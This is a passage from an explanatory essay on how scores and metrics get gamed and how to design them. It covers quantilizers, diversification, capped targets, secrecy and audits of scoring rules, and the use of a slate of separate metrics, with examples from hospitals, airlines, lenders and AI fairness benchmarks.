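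A designer can also randomise the selection instead of the weights. Thomas and Uminsky mention *quantilizers*, which choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. This protects against options that score highly because of a rare, enormous error, but gives worse results when the score is sound. With one judge and normally distributed errors, a manuscript chosen at random from the top half has an average quality of 0.56, compared with 1.88 for one from the top 1%. The method also depends on most of the initial options being safe.

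*Diversification* adds measures of things that the score leaves out. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, art has a weight of zero, and adding even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. But extra measures help little if people can game them all in the same way. For example, a school that changes its pupils' answers on reading and arithmetic tests can do the same on tests in other subjects.

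Another option is to reward people for reaching a target and give nothing extra beyond it, which limits maximisation. A salesperson who has met the target has less reason to pressure customers. However, people game targets too. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals in the 2000s met targets for emergency waiting times by cancelling operations to free up staff, keeping patients in queues of ambulances and counting trolleys in corridors as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

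A limit can also become a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of limits on how many hours an airline crew may work. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may have ended up working more than before.

### Secrecy and accountability

Keeping a scoring rule secret makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for people with a fair complaint to challenge it. If a lender rejects an applicant under a secret rule, the applicant can't find errors in the rule or learn what to change. Secrecy can also lead honest people to waste effort. In Kenya, people who did not know the formula tended to change their behaviour in the wrong direction.

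The acceptable level of secrecy depends on who uses the score. Manheim argues that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private companies. CMS publishes its rating method and, according to the agency's January 2026 webinar, considered public comments before settling on the safety rule. Secrecy is easier to justify for a spam filter, since publishing its exact rules would immediately help spammers. X, for example, publishes its weights but not the switch that controls whether its labels for reply-seeking posts affect the ranking.

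An exam board can publish the syllabus and marking rules in advance, keep the questions secret until the day of the exam, and release them afterwards. A platform could make a similar compromise between secrecy and openness by publishing its aims and the components of its score immediately, and its exact thresholds after it has replaced them. Outsiders could then check past decisions, although someone harmed by a current rule would have to wait until it was replaced.

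Outside auditors could inspect the rules in the meantime without making them public. But a survey of the field, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that auditors have trouble getting full access to the systems they examine. Access may not be enough either. Geiger et al. (2024) found that none of the audits they studied resolved the dispute behind it, though they did open up wider discussion of how institutions used the algorithms. Geiger et al. describe transparency as a resource that does not guarantee accountability. An audit of a secret score is therefore a poor substitute for a right of appeal unless someone has the power to act on the audit's findings.

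### Several metrics and one decision

Thomas and Uminsky prefer a slate of separate metrics to a single combined one. To judge whether a technology company treats under-represented groups fairly, they would look at promotions, retention and share ownership as well as hiring, and listen to employees' accounts. They cite the Japanese company SoftBank, which uses performance metrics for three time horizons to make gaming harder. They also want the people a metric affects to help design it.

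A slate still requires a trade-off between the metrics, because somebody has to promote one employee or launch one model. However, that trade-off need not be a weighted sum. A manager who looks at the accuracy and diversity of the three recommendation models and picks B has made a consistent choice that no weights could reproduce.

Many decisions don't need a complete ranking. A regulator may only have to check that every product meets certain minimums, and a teacher can use separate marks to decide what each pupil should practise next. Different users may also want different things from the same kind of system. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* gives the example of AI systems that write captions for images. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender, while some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing it.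 Averaging a test that rewards correct guesses with one that rewards not guessing would hide this conflict. With separate results, a developer can choose a system that suits the particular use.

A slate is of little use for ordering posts on a feed, because the system does this too often for people to consider each case. It is more useful when people decide which version of the ranking formula to launch. The feed still ranks posts by a single score, but the people choosing the formula can see which metrics improved and which got worse.

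Separate metrics also leave more room for discretion. Manheim points out that managers can cite whichever metrics support a promotion they wanted anyway. A fixed formula at least treats identical records identically. An organisation that uses a slate of metrics can limit this problem by setting minimums before it sees the candidates and recording why it accepted a loss on one metric for a gain on another. Anyone who disagrees can then challenge that reason, which is harder when an unexplained weight sets the trade-off.
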